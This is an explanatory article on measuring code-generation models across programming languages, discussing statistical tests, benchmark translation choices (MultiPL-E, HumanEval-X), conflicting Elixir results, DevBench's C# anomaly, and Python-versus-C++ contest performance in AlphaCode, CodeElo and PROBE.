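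The median pass@1 was 25% in Java, 23% in both Python and JavaScript, and 16% in C++. The researchers ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the spread within the groups would predict. It gave p = 0.46, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The paper's summary takes this as a sign that small models generalise across languages, but its discussion warns readers not to mistake a lack of significance for equal performance.

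How large would a gap have to be for this test to find it? The groups are the four languages, and each contains 20 scores, one per model. The models differ enormously. On the original HumanEval problems, Hasan and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 3% for the weakest and 73% for the strongest, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The published test result implies a similar spread on HumanEvalPack, if the medians stand in for the averages. The difference between two averages of 20 such scores has a standard error of

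20 × √(2/20) ≈ 6.3 points

and a test needs a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of finding it. That comes to roughly 18 points. The observed gap of 9 points between Java and C++ is only half as large, and about the same as CodeGeeX's gap between Python and Go. A gap of that size would probably have gone undetected in this study even if it was entirely real.

The weakness is the choice of test. The same 20 models wrote programs in all four languages, but the test treats the scores as if they came from 80 unrelated models. It therefore counts the differences between strong and weak models as noise, which obscures the differences between languages.

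A paired test would compare each model's score in one language with its own score in the other. Suppose that all 20 models had scored exactly 5 points lower in C++ than in Java. In the unpaired analysis, this gap would be less than one standard error, so it would look like chance. A paired test would take into account that all 20 models did worse in the same language. If each model were equally likely to do worse in either language, that would happen about twice in a million tries.

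## When the problem is not the same in every language

A paired test on many problems still depends on the model facing the same problem in each language, which is hard to arrange. Most of the older test problems were first written in Python, and moving one to another language means converting the description, examples, types and tests. Each conversion involves choices that can make the problem easier or harder. Some newer benchmarks have separate problems for each language, so a difference between two scores may come from the problems rather than the language.

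### Translating a test by program

In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) translated HumanEval from Python into 18 other languages, including Java, C++, Bash, Lua and Racket. They wrote 18 small programs to do this, whereas Zheng and colleagues translated it by hand. Cassano and colleagues also converted MBPP, a set of about 400 mostly easier Python exercises.

The programs that convert coding problems from Python into other languages can be short because they convert only the first line of the function, the description, the examples and the tests. The model writes the solution, so they never have to translate one. A program that could translate any Python code into Rust would be very hard to write. The converter for Racket has 38 lines of code and the one for Swift has 479.

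One HumanEval problem asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list. With the name and description shortened, it looks like this in Python:

```python
def lsi(lst: List[int]) -> Tuple[Optional[int], Optional[int]]:
    """Return the largest negative and the smallest positive
    integer in a list, with None for a missing one.
    >>> lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
    (None, 1)
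    """
```

assert lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
```

The last line is one of the hidden tests, and the model sees everything above it. The conversion to Rust has four steps:

1. The program converts the signature. Types are optional in Python but compulsory in Rust, so "List[int]" becomes "Vec<isize>". Cassano and colleagues added missing types to HumanEval themselves and inferred those for MBPP from the values in its tests.
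2. It turns the description into a Rust comment and replaces Python's vocabulary, so that "list" becomes "vector".
3. It converts the values in the examples but keeps Python's ">>>" layout, because many languages have no equivalent.
4. It converts each test value by value and chooses a comparison that checks lists item by item, as Python's does.

By these rules the Rust version is roughly:

```rust
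/// Return the largest negative and the smallest positive
/// integer in a vector, with None for a missing one.
/// >>> lsi(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
/// (None, Some(1))
fn lsi(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>) {

assert_eq!(lsi(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
```

Rust has a separate type for a number that may be missing, and a number of that type must be written in a wrapper, so 1 becomes "Some(1)".

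Some Python values have no close equivalent in other languages. Perl has no true and false, so the Perl prompts ask for 1 or an empty string instead. Bash programs usually pass lists around as text with spaces between the items, so the Bash prompts explain this encoding in comments. Java has no built-in tuple, a fixed group of values such as the pair in the example, so the Java version uses a class from an add-on library called javatuples. To solve the Java version, a model must also know that library.

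This seems to have hurt Codex on Java problems with tuples. In Cassano and colleagues' statistical analysis, a tuple in the problem lowered Codex's odds of passing about eleven times as much in Java as in Python. JavaScript has no tuples either, but its translations use ordinary arrays, and Codex did well on the same problems.

When converting the problems, Cassano and colleagues left out three of the 164 in every language, and up to five more in some statically typed languages because those languages cannot express types such as "any value at all". If Codex would have failed all five, leaving them out would raise a 46% pass rate by about 1.5 points.

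### How much the wording matters

Cassano and colleagues measured the effect of their choices by giving Codex four versions of the HumanEval prompts. This Codex was newer than the one Chen and colleagues described, and OpenAI had trained it on several languages. The table compares each version of the prompts with the one in which only the examples were translated.

| Examples in the prompt | Vocabulary | pass@1 compared with translated examples alone |
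|---|---|---|
| Python's | Python's | No significant difference (p = 0.2) |
| Translated | Translated | Slightly higher (p = 0.03) |
| None | Python's | Lower (p < 0.001) |

On average, Codex needed examples but could read them in Python's notation. Translating the prompt into the target language's terms made little difference where Codex already did well, but it seemed to matter more in Bash, PHP, Perl, R, Rust, Swift and TypeScript. A tester who leaves the prompts in Python's terms will therefore overstate the performance gap for some languages.

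Smaller details also changed the scores. Perl functions do not name their inputs, so the translated prompt includes a line that does. Removing that line lowered Codex's pass@1 in Perl by 8 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between Python and Go in the CodeGeeX study. Switching from single-line to multi-line comments raised pass@1 by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 in PHP.

Cassano and colleagues found no overall difference between languages with and without static typing. Types could help a model by narrowing its choices or hurt it by adding something to get wrong. Removing types from the Python prompts had no significant effect. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, replacing every type in the signature with "Any" lowered pass@1 by 2.5 points. Cassano and colleagues suggest that precise types help where programmers normally write them, perhaps because the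 prompt then looks more like good code from the training data.

They also ran Codex's TypeScript programs without checking the types first, and the pass rate did not change significantly. Most of the programs the type checker rejected would have failed the tests anyway. This is evidence against strict types as a cause of the language gap, at least in TypeScript. It does not settle the question for Go. Zheng and colleagues blamed Go's ban on unused variables, and a program rejected for an unused variable might otherwise have passed the tests.

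### JavaScript above Python, and the case of Lua

Even for one model, the size of a language gap can depend on which exercises the testers translate. With the full translation, Codex had a pass@1 of 45.9% in Python and did 2.3 points better in JavaScript, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.43). Its results in C++, Scala and TypeScript were also not significantly different from those in Python. This was surprising because people had written the problems for Python. On MBPP, however, Codex did best in Python and significantly worse in each of the other 18 languages. The MBPP prompts contain no examples, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

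Cassano and colleagues also thought the JavaScript result made it unlikely that memorized Python solutions had raised Codex's Python score much, since the translated problems were new. That argument is not conclusive, because memorization could have raised the Python score to match the score in a language Codex was actually better at.

Cassano and colleagues sorted the languages into four popularity classes, based on their share of GitHub activity and their rank in the TIOBE index. Codex did best in the most popular class, which includes Java, C++ and JavaScript. It did worse in the next class, which includes Go and PHP, and worse still in the two least popular classes, which scored almost the same.

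Lua was the main exception. It accounted for only 0.2% of GitHub activity, yet it was Codex's ninth-best language, with a pass@1 above 40%. Cassano and colleagues do not explain why. Lua is a small language with a single data structure, the table, which may give a model fewer ways to make mistakes. Ease of translation alone does not explain the result, because Codex did badly in Racket, whose translator is even shorter than Lua's 43-line one.

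The other two models in the study, InCoder and Salesforce's CodeGen, also tended to do better in more popular languages. CodeGen was strongest in the languages used in its final training stage. It did almost as well in TypeScript, which was not among them but closely resembles JavaScript.

Codex's failures in Python, C#, Swift and Racket show some of the difficulties of writing in a rare language. In all four, the most common failure was a program that ran but gave a wrong answer. Codex also often referred to names that did not exist, and Cassano and colleagues counted 5,814 such references in Racket, compared with 2,942 in Python. Some Racket programs used "return", a Python keyword that Racket does not have, and more than 2,000 had missing or unmatched brackets.

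In 608 cases, Codex wrote a web page or formatted text instead of Racket code. Racket files start with the line "#lang racket", which looks like a heading in Markdown, a common document format. Cassano and colleagues suspect that Codex had seen little Racket and mistook it for Markdown. This kind of failure comes from how the prompt looks, not from the algorithm.

### Built-in functions that disagree

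A translation can also change what counts as a right answer. One HumanEval problem asks for the average of the whole numbers from n to m, rounded to the nearest whole number and written in binary. For 20 and 33 the average is 26.5, and the expected answer is "0b11010", which is 26. The obvious Python program gives this result because Python's round function rounds a number halfway between two whole numbers to the even one, and its bin function puts "0b" in front of a binary number.

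The obvious Java program fails the same test. Java's Math.round rounds 26.5 up to 27, and Integer.toBinaryString adds no prefix, so the result is "11011". Both programs follow the description, since 26.5 is as near to 27 as to 26, but the expected answer is based on Python's behavior.

A person who translates the problem by hand, as Zheng and colleagues did for HumanEval-X, can change the expected answer to suit Java. This makes the task equally natural in both languages but slightly changes what is being asked. Cassano and colleagues' method keeps the original answer, which can make the task harder in the new language. It copies the string "0b11010" into the JavaScript tests, although JavaScript's own functions behave like Java's here. A model writing JavaScript therefore has to add the prefix and imitate Python's rounding, and it can learn this only from the examples in the prompt. Ivanova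 and colleagues avoided converting types by posing every problem as plain input and output, but the expected output can still follow Python's conventions.

### Elixir, first on one test and last on another

Elixir has little public code, but it ranked first of 20 languages on AutoCodeBench, a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team. *Why Elixir Is the Best Language for LLMs* (Davenport, 2026) presents the result on the blog of CodeMySpec, a vendor of AI coding tools. Of the Elixir problems, 97.5% were solved by at least one of the more than 30 models, compared with 63.3% of the Python problems, the lowest share for any language. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems and 52.4% of the problems overall.

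A test on LeetCode gave nearly the opposite result. Alex Svetkin, in a 2026 article for HackerNoon that The Tech Panda republished, gave five models the same 100 problems in four languages. LeetCode's judge accepted these shares of their programs:

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 94% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 84% | 93% | 78% | 83% |
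| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 82% | 77% | 39% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 73% | 65% | 65% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 51% | 35% |

Four of the five models did far worse in Elixir than in Python. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 73 problems in Python and 30 in Elixir.

The two results conflict only if AutoCodeBench poses the same problems in every language, and it almost certainly does not. According to Davenport, its 3,920 problems are spread evenly over 20 languages, about 196 each. That count fits either shared or separate problems, but the scores make shared problems hard to believe. At least 67 of the 196 would have to be problems that some model solved in Elixir and no model solved in Python, even though most models in the LeetCode test were much stronger in Python. More probably, each language has its own problems, and those for Elixir are easier or have more lenient tests. If so, the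 ranking cannot show that models are better at one language than another.

Davenport points out that the Elixir advantage appears in models from several companies, with and without extended reasoning, and to some extent in base models, which have had no post-training. An easier set of Elixir problems would produce the same pattern, because it would help every model.

Davenport also reports Valim's explanations for the result. Elixir never changes a value in place, so a reader can understand a function without tracking what other code does to its data. The language has stayed compatible with its older versions since 2014, so old training examples still work. Valim's other explanations are documentation with examples that run as tests, quick compiler warnings, and tools for inspecting a running application. These may well help a coding agent, a model that writes, runs and corrects code over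 many steps, but they can do little for a model that writes one short program and never runs it. The first two explanations should also have applied on LeetCode, but Elixir came last there for four of the five models.

Elixir never changes a value in place, which may even be a handicap on LeetCode. Many contest algorithms update an array thousands of times, and an Elixir list is slow to look up by position. Svetkin counted both wrong answers and time-outs as failures, so we can't tell from the results whether speed was the problem.

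The LeetCode test has the better design for this question because all four languages share the same problems. Svetkin chose 100 problems (15 easy, 59 medium and 26 hard) published between October 2025 and February 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them. His article does not explain how he picked them from that period. Even with shared problems, an unbalanced selection could favor one language, for instance if many of the problems relied on fast array updates.

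The significance test suits the data less well. Svetkin treated a gap as significant if it exceeded

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / 100)

where p is the average pass rate in the two languages. Like the analysis by Hasan and colleagues, the formula ignores the pairing, so it can miss real gaps.

Svetkin did not publish how many problems each model solved in both languages, but the pass rates put bounds on McNemar's test statistic. For the three models that lost 30 or 43 points in Elixir, it would be at least 19, far above the significance threshold of 3.84. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a gap of 15 points, it would be between 2.6 and 15, and above 4.5 if the same problems tended to be hard in both languages.

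The choice of test matters more for Rust. Svetkin reported no significant gap between Python and Rust for any model, using a threshold of about 12.3 points. Yet GPT-5 mini's gap was 13 points, and McNemar's test would give a statistic of at least 6.3. One result of that size among the study's 15 comparisons could still be due to chance, but the data do not show that Rust did as well as Python.

Svetkin attributes the Elixir gap to the amount of training code. GitHub has about 26.5 million public repositories in Python, 1 million in Rust and 120,000 in Elixir. But Gemini 3 Flash did as well in Elixir as in Python, so a small supply of public code does not always lead to a gap.

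Svetkin also found gaps between two dialects of SQL, the language for querying databases. On 321 LeetCode database problems, all five models scored 10 to 19 points higher in MySQL than in Oracle SQL. LeetCode users had published 15 times as many solutions in MySQL, and many of the problems were old enough to be in the training data, so the gap may partly reflect memorized MySQL answers.

### The 9.9% score in C#

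Claude Opus 4.7 had a pass@1 of 54.1% in Python and 9.9% in C# on DevBench, a code-completion test in which a model fills a gap in an existing program. Golnari, Kumarappan and colleagues (*DevBench*, 2026) set 300 tasks in each of six languages. They chose the types of task by studying more than a billion suggestions a code-completion tool had made to developers, then had three older language models write the tasks.

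The tasks differ across languages because Golnari and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each language and type of task, aimed at what is distinctive in that language. One C# task uses C#'s special notation for slicing arrays, and one JavaScript task depends on an object that intercepts the `in` operator. The Python and C# scores therefore come from different problems, so the 44-point difference between them is not strictly a language gap.

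An earlier version of DevBench put the tests for Java, C# and C++ in the code after the gap, where a model could read them, but kept the tests for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript in a separate section. The current version hides the tests in all six languages.

However, all nine models attempted the same C# tasks, so it is fair to compare them with one another. The table also shows similarity to the reference answer, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1, and a judge's score. For the judge's score, another language model rated each completion from 0 to 10 for relevance and helpfulness without running it.

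| Model | pass@1, Python | pass@1, C# | Similarity, C# | Judge's score, C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.2% | 43.7% | 0.61 | 9.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.6% | 38.6% | 0.67 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.6% | 33.7% | 0.44 | 6.16 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 31.5% | 29.9% | 0.48 | 6.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 30.5% | 28.1% | 0.40 | 6.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.5% | 18.6% | 0.21 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.4% | 17.7% | 0.38 | 5.06 |
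| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.1% | 9.9% | 0.12 | 5.85 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 44.6% | 0.0% | 0.00 | 9.26 |

Five models scored within five points of their Python results on the C# tasks, so the tasks were not unusually hard. The failures were specific to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5. Golnari and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.7's low score reflects a real weakness in C# rather than a measurement artifact, because the similarity of its answers to the reference answers fell sharply along with its pass rate.

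That agreement is weak evidence, because a fault that emptied or garbled the completions before scoring would have sharply lowered both measures. Mistral's results suggest such a fault. A similarity of 0.00 over 300 tasks means its completions shared almost nothing with the reference answers, yet even a bad C# program shares braces, semicolons and variable names with a good one. The judge, however, gave Mistral's C# completions 9.26 out of 10, about the same as its completions in other languages. The judge almost certainly scored different text from the other two measures.

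Opus 4.7's figures fit the same explanation. Its pass@1 and similarity in C# were each about a fifth of their averages in the other five languages, as expected if about four in five completions had been lost and the rest were of ordinary quality. The judge's score was close to normal. An outdated C# compiler could lower the pass rate but not the similarity, so it would not explain the pattern.

None of this proves a fault. The judge often rated faulty code highly, and the share of completions whose first line matched the reference fell less than the other two measures, to about 30% of its usual level. Golnari and colleagues do not break down the C# failures by type of error, so the cause remains unknown. Reading a few dozen of the failed completions would probably reveal it.

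## Contest problems in Python and in C++

Zheng and colleagues' first conjecture is that features of a language make some problems easier to solve in it. Contest problems are a good test of this because their plain-text format avoids most of the translation problems of HumanEval. Most of the evidence compares Python with C++. Python has more built in, while C++ programmers have to write out more, but their programs run much faster.

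### A problem that is easier in Python

The factorial of n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. A Python program that reads n and prints n! exactly takes five lines:

```python
n = int(input())
result = 1
for i in range(2, n + 1):
    result *= i
print(result)
```

The same method in C++ looks like this:

```cpp
#include <iostream>

int main() {
    long long n, result = 1;
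    std::cin >> n;
    for (long long i = 2; i <= n; i++) {
        result *= i;
    }
    std::cout << result << "\n";
}
```

For n = 20, both programs print 2432902008176640000. For n = 21, the Python program prints the correct 51090942171709440000, while the C++ program typically prints −4249290049419214848, because 21! is more than five times the largest number a 64-bit "long long" can hold. The C++ program compiles and runs without any warning. Python's integers grow as needed, so they don't overflow.

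A correct C++ program can store the result as a list of digits and multiply them one at a time, as people do on paper:

```cpp
std::vector<int> digits = {1};   // last digit first
for (int i = 2; i <= n; i++) {
    int carry = 0;
    for (int &d : digits) {
        int x = d * i + carry;
        d = x % 10;
        carry = x / 10;
    }
    while (carry > 0) {
        digits.push_back(carry % 10);
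        carry /= 10;
    }
}
```

The program then prints the digits in reverse order. The method is the same, but a model writing C++ has to recognize that 64 bits are too few and then write extra code that it could get wrong.

Contest setters often reduce this difference by asking only for the remainder after dividing the answer by 1,000,000,007. A program can then take the remainder after every multiplication, so the numbers fit in 64 bits. A C++ program can still overflow if it multiplies two ordinary "int" values, because an "int" usually has 32 bits and the product can need about 60.

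The same mistake can also get different verdicts in different languages. Nogueira and colleagues read samples of the failed programs in their PROBE study and found that integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its type, led to wrong answers in C, C++ and Java but to crashes in Rust, which checks for overflow in debug mode. One Rust program crashed while raising a number to a power, a calculation that would have given the right result in Python.

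### A problem that is too slow in Python

Suppose a contest problem lists 4,000 items, each with a weight and a value, and asks for the greatest total value that fits in a bag with a capacity of 100,000. The standard method keeps a list of the best value for every capacity up to 100,000 and updates it once for each item. That takes up to 4,000 × 100,000 = 4 × 10^8 steps. In Python, the main loop is:

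```python
for w, v in zip(weights, values):
    for c in range(capacity, w - 1, -1):
        best[c] = max(best[c], best[c - w] + v)
```

In C++, it is:

```cpp
for (size_t i = 0; i < weights.size(); i++)
    for (int c = capacity; c >= weights[i]; c--)
        best[c] = max(best[c], best[c - weights[i]] + values[i]);
```

As a rough guide, C++ does a billion such steps per second and standard Python about ten million. The C++ program would finish in about half a second and the Python program in around 40 seconds. Contests typically allow a few seconds, and the Codeforces problem that *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* uses as its main example had a limit of two seconds.

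A Python programmer could still pass by using NumPy, a library that runs operations on whole arrays in fast compiled code. With "best" as a NumPy array, a single line replaces the inner loop:

```python
best[w:] = np.maximum(best[w:], best[:-w] + v)
```

This version would take around a second. PyPy, an alternative version of Python that compiles loops while they run, might also be fast enough. Whether either is available depends on the judge. A model writing Python therefore needs to know the method, see that the plain loop is too slow, and know a faster way to write it, while in C++ the plain loop is fast enough to pass.

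### AlphaCode's programs in both languages

DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, was an early large-scale attempt to solve contest problems. Each prompt began with a random difficulty rating, random topic tags and the name of a language, which was Python for half the programs and C++ for the other half. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement (about 99%), and submitted at most ten of the rest.

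The model's pre-training data contained more than five times as much C++ (290 GB) as Python (54 GB). The contest data for the next stage of training had an average of 493 C++ submissions and 281 Python submissions per problem. Of these, 27% of the C++ submissions and 47% of the Python ones were correct, so the model had about 130 correct examples per problem in each language.

Despite the larger supply of C++ code, the 9-billion-parameter version of the model wrote syntactically valid programs 89.5% of the time in Python and 61.6% of the time in C++. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* concludes that C++ syntax is harder to master.

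The two percentages measure slightly different things, however. A C++ program counted as valid if it compiled, and a compiler rejects undeclared variables, mismatched types and missing libraries as well as syntax errors. A Python program counted as valid if it had no syntax errors, even if it used an undeclared variable. Some of the 28-point difference therefore comes from the stricter check on C++.

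The published solve rates combine the two languages. AlphaCode's best version solved 34.2% of the validation problems with at most ten submissions each. The closest comparison is between two versions of a smaller model with 1 billion parameters. DeepMind trained one on code in all languages and the other only on Python, and the Python-only version also wrote only Python. With 100,000 generated programs and ten submissions per problem, the version trained on all languages solved 21.5% of the problems and the Python-only version solved 15.5%. But the Python-only version was also pre-trained on less than a tenth as much code, so this result does not show that C++ programs succeed more often.

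These solve rates are also a poor measure of speed. DeepMind's researchers checked one accepted program for each of 50 problems that the smaller model had solved. About 4% of the programs were wrong, and another 42% were correct but too slow for the contest's limits. The tests had too few large inputs to catch the slow ones.

Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, measured the speed of some AlphaCode programs directly. They took 22 Codeforces problems for which DeepMind had published a correct program in each language, generated inputs of the largest size each problem allowed, and ran every program 100 times. One might expect the Python programs to time out more often. But going by the published running times, nine C++ programs and only five Python programs reached the five-second cutoff. (The text of the study counts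 eight in C++.)

On four of the problems, the programs in both languages were too slow. On one of the easiest, the Python program took 0.23 seconds and the C++ program timed out. On another easy problem, the C++ program took 0.09 seconds and the Python program timed out. The method a program used evidently mattered more than its language. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues also read some of the programs and found needless nested loops in the ones for harder problems.

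The study kept only problems with an accepted program in both languages, so it left out any that AlphaCode had solved in C++ but not in Python. Python's slowness would matter most on those problems, so leaving them out makes the choice of language look less important than it is.

### CodeElo: models write Python but do better in C++

*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) tested 33 models on 387 problems from Codeforces contests held between May and November 2024, giving each model up to eight attempts per problem. It submitted the models' programs to Codeforces, so they faced the same hidden tests and time limits as human contestants' programs.

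They scored the models with Elo ratings, which compare them with the people who took part in each contest. If a model finishes in place m among n human participants with ratings r₁, r₂ and so on, its rating r is the number that solves

m = 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r₁)/400)) + … + 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rₙ)/400))

Each term is the estimated chance that one participant finishes ahead of a competitor rated r, so the sum is the expected number of people ahead. Suppose a contest has 1,000 participants, all rated 1400. A model that finishes 500th gets a rating of 1400, and one that finishes 250th gets about 1591. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average rating of the 33, 1578, which was above the ratings of nearly 90% of human participants.

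When the prompt did not name a language, nearly all the models used Python more than 95% of the time. Human contestants mostly use C++. In a random sample of 250 of their submissions to Codeforces, 201 were in C++.

Quan and colleagues then told several of the models which language to use. All of them earned a higher rating in C++ than in Python, and they also did better in C++ than when they chose the language themselves. Since most models did best in C++, the team used it for their main results. They noted that earlier contest benchmarks had mostly tested models in Python and so may have understated what the models could do.

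A single contest gives a noisy rating, because solving one more problem can greatly raise a weak model's rating. For most models, the standard deviation between contests was 300 to 500 points. Averaging over 54 contests reduces the standard deviation to about 50 points, so a small gap between the languages could be due to chance for any one model. Chance is a less likely explanation when every model does better in the same language.

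The team attributed the difference to speed, because contest problems limit running time and C++ programs are faster. They based this on what human contestants do rather than on a count of the Python programs that ran out of time. Training data could produce the same result. If most public contest solutions are in C++, a model may have learned contest methods mainly from C++ code and may be more likely to find the right one when writing C++. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), a study that tested two models only in Python, lists this possibility as a limitation of its results.

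### How time limits affect the comparison

If speed matters, C++ should have the largest advantage on problems with strict time limits and large tests. The evidence mostly fits this. When Hadhoud and colleagues tested some of their models in both languages, nearly all did better in C++, with or without an explanation of the solution. They report that Python programs often exceeded the time limit even when the algorithm was correct. Under the six-second limit that Ivanova and colleagues used, Python had a small advantage.

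Small tests can hide the effect almost entirely. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* tested two models only in Python, and hardly any programs exceeded the time limit. The paper attributes this partly to its use of the contests' public tests, which are few and small. There, the 40-second program for packing the bag might have only a few dozen items to pack and finish immediately.

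Speed can't explain everything, though. Phi-4 did about equally well in both languages on Codeforces, as scored by the official judge. The better language can also depend on the model. *CodeGolf Bench* (2026) tested nine models on problems that ask for the shortest possible program. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick did better in Python, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B did better in C++. Features of the languages alone cannot explain this difference, because they are the same for every model.

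### Different kinds of failure in PROBE

Nogueira and colleagues sorted every test result by type, which, unlike a pass rate, helps show why programs fail. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,651 problems from two Japanese contest sites, with five programs per problem in each language.

Their figures are shares of test runs, averaged over programs and problems. If a program passes six of eight tests and times out on the other two, it counts as 75% passed and 25% timed out. These shares are higher than pass@1, which counts only programs that pass every test. The table shows the rounded results for Python and C++.

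| Model and language | Passed | Wrong answer | Timed out | Crashed | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, Python | 70% | 23% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, C++ | 68% | 25% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 57% | 18% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, C++ | 57% | 20% | 15% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, Python | 44% | 37% | 11% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, C++ | 42% | 38% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
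| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Python | 41% | 34% | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, C++ | 40% | 37% | 10% | 2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Python | 38% | 34% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, C++ | 35% | 32% | 5% | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Python | 36% | 38% | 12% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, C++ | 34% | 42% | 8% | 3% | 13% |

Each model's share of passed tests in Python was within three percentage points of its share in C++, but the failures differed considerably. All six models had more time-outs and crashes in Python and more programs that did not compile in C++. These disadvantages roughly canceled out, so the choice of language would seem hardly to matter if a study reported only pass rates.

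Some mistakes that cause a compile error in C++ cause a crash in Python, because Python doesn't detect them until the program is running. Nogueira and colleagues found that many Python crashes came from missing imports and misplaced variables, which a compiler would have caught. It is therefore fairer to compare the languages on crashes and compile errors combined. These made up 18% of test runs in Python and 29% in C++ for Qwen2.5 14B, and 2% and 4% for GPT-4.1 mini.

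Even the combined figures overstate the problem in C++ a little, because a C++ program that does not compile fails every test, while a Python program with a mistake in a rarely used line can still pass most of them.

How much trouble C++'s stricter rules cause also depends on the model. Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B are the same size, but the second had extra training on code. In C++, compile errors made 26% of tests fail for the first and 11% for the second. Averaged over all five languages in the study, Qwen2.5 14B's share of tests failing this way rose from 13% on the easiest problems to 39% on the hardest, which call for longer programs.

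Many compile errors were easy to fix. One C++ program, for example, used a standard library tool without the line that loads it. When Nogueira and colleagues showed the models the error messages and allowed two rounds of corrections, the share of C++ tests that failed because of compile errors fell by an average of 5 percentage points, and the share that passed rose by 6. Time-outs fell by 2 points. Wrong answers stayed about the same, which suggests that most of the repaired programs already used a correct method.

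### Why Python programs timed out more often

PROBE sets a separate time limit for each language, equal to three times the longest running time of any reference solution in that language. Even with separate limits, every model timed out more often in Python than in C++. The reference solutions were human submissions that the contest sites had accepted. If the slowest accepted programs in both languages took about as long as the sites allowed, PROBE's limits would be similar in both languages, and Python programs would get little extra time to make up for Python's slowness.

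Most of the time-outs the researchers examined came from inefficient algorithms, though, and would probably have happened in any language. In one problem, the task is to count the triples of integers a, b and c, each from 1 to N, for which a + b, b + c and c + a are all multiples of K. A model's program tried every triple. For N = 100,000 there are 10^15 triples, and at a billion steps per second, a C++ version would need more than 11 days.

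A little algebra reduces the problem to a handful of steps in either language. The three conditions hold only if a, b and c leave the same remainder when divided by K, and that remainder must be 0 or K/2. If x numbers up to N leave remainder 0 and y leave remainder K/2, the answer is x³ + y³. If K is odd, y is 0.

Wrong answers can also have little to do with the language. Another problem asks whether √a + √b is less than √c. A model's C++ program calculated the square roots and compared them, and it failed a test in which the two sides were almost equal, because computers store such roots only approximately. Python's ordinary decimal numbers have the same weakness. A program can avoid it by squaring both sides twice, which leaves only whole numbers:

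c − a − b > 0 and 4ab < (c − a − b)²

In Python this works for whole numbers of any size, but in C++ the programmer also has to make sure the products fit in 64 bits.

### Which failures count against the model

A failure can be the model's fault only if a passing program exists in the language the user asked for. Every problem in PROBE had at least three reference solutions in Python and three in C++ that passed all the tests, so no failure there was due to an impossible task, although one language may still make a task harder than the other.

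The factorial problem is harder in C++ for people too, because C++ has no built-in unlimited integers. But a C++ solution exists, so a model whose program prints a negative number for 21! has made a mistake. A correct Python program is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because a model can write one without considering the size of the result.

Compile errors count against the model even when its method is right, since a user who asks for C++ needs a program that compiles.

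Time-outs are harder to classify. If no Python program can finish within the limit, the failure is due to the test, not the model. If a better method or a library such as NumPy would make the Python program fast enough, the model has missed a solution, even though a C++ program could have passed without it. A tester can often distinguish these cases by checking whether any human contestant passed the problem in Python. CodeElo's ratings do not show how many of its problems could not be solved in Python within the time limit, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the C++ advantage reflects a weakness in the models.

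A tester can also raise the time limit for Python. With a limit of one minute, the plain Python program for the bag problem would finish, but the program that tries all 10^15 triples would still fail. A program that passes only with the longer limit has a sound method but runs slowly.

When the user leaves the language open, the model doesn't have to use Python, so a time-out that a C++ program would have avoided is the model's failure. Quan and colleagues recommend training models to use C++ when running time is critical. Models still used Python by default in 2026. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and when it ruled out the original program's language, the models overwhelmingly chose Python.

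## Models trained mostly in Python, and languages with little code

Models differ greatly in how much worse they do in other languages than in Python. In the twelve-language comparison by Ivanova and colleagues, the drop on the same problems ranges from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points. The most likely cause of these differences is how each developer trained its model.

### One set of problems in twelve languages

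Multi-LCB extends LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces that tests models only in Python. The AtCoder and Codeforces problems already use an input/output format, and a script converts LeetCode's function problems to it.

In one LeetCode problem, the function is given a list of energies, [3, 2, 2], and a starting energy, 2, and should return 3. After conversion, the program reads "3 2 2" from one line and "2" from the next, and prints "3". The script converts both the examples in the problem statement and the hidden tests this way.

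In this format, every program has to read its own input, which takes more code in some languages than in others. In Python, one line reads the list:

```python
energies = list(map(int, input().split()))
```

In Rust, it takes several steps:

```rust
let mut line = String::new();
std::io::stdin().read_line(&mut line).unwrap();
let energies: Vec<i64> = line
    .split_whitespace()
    .map(|x| x.parse().unwrap())
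    .collect();
```

Ivanova and colleagues found that programs in Java, C# and Go crashed far more often than Python programs, and they blame the code that reads the input. They also warn that some models may have failed on the format rather than the problem.

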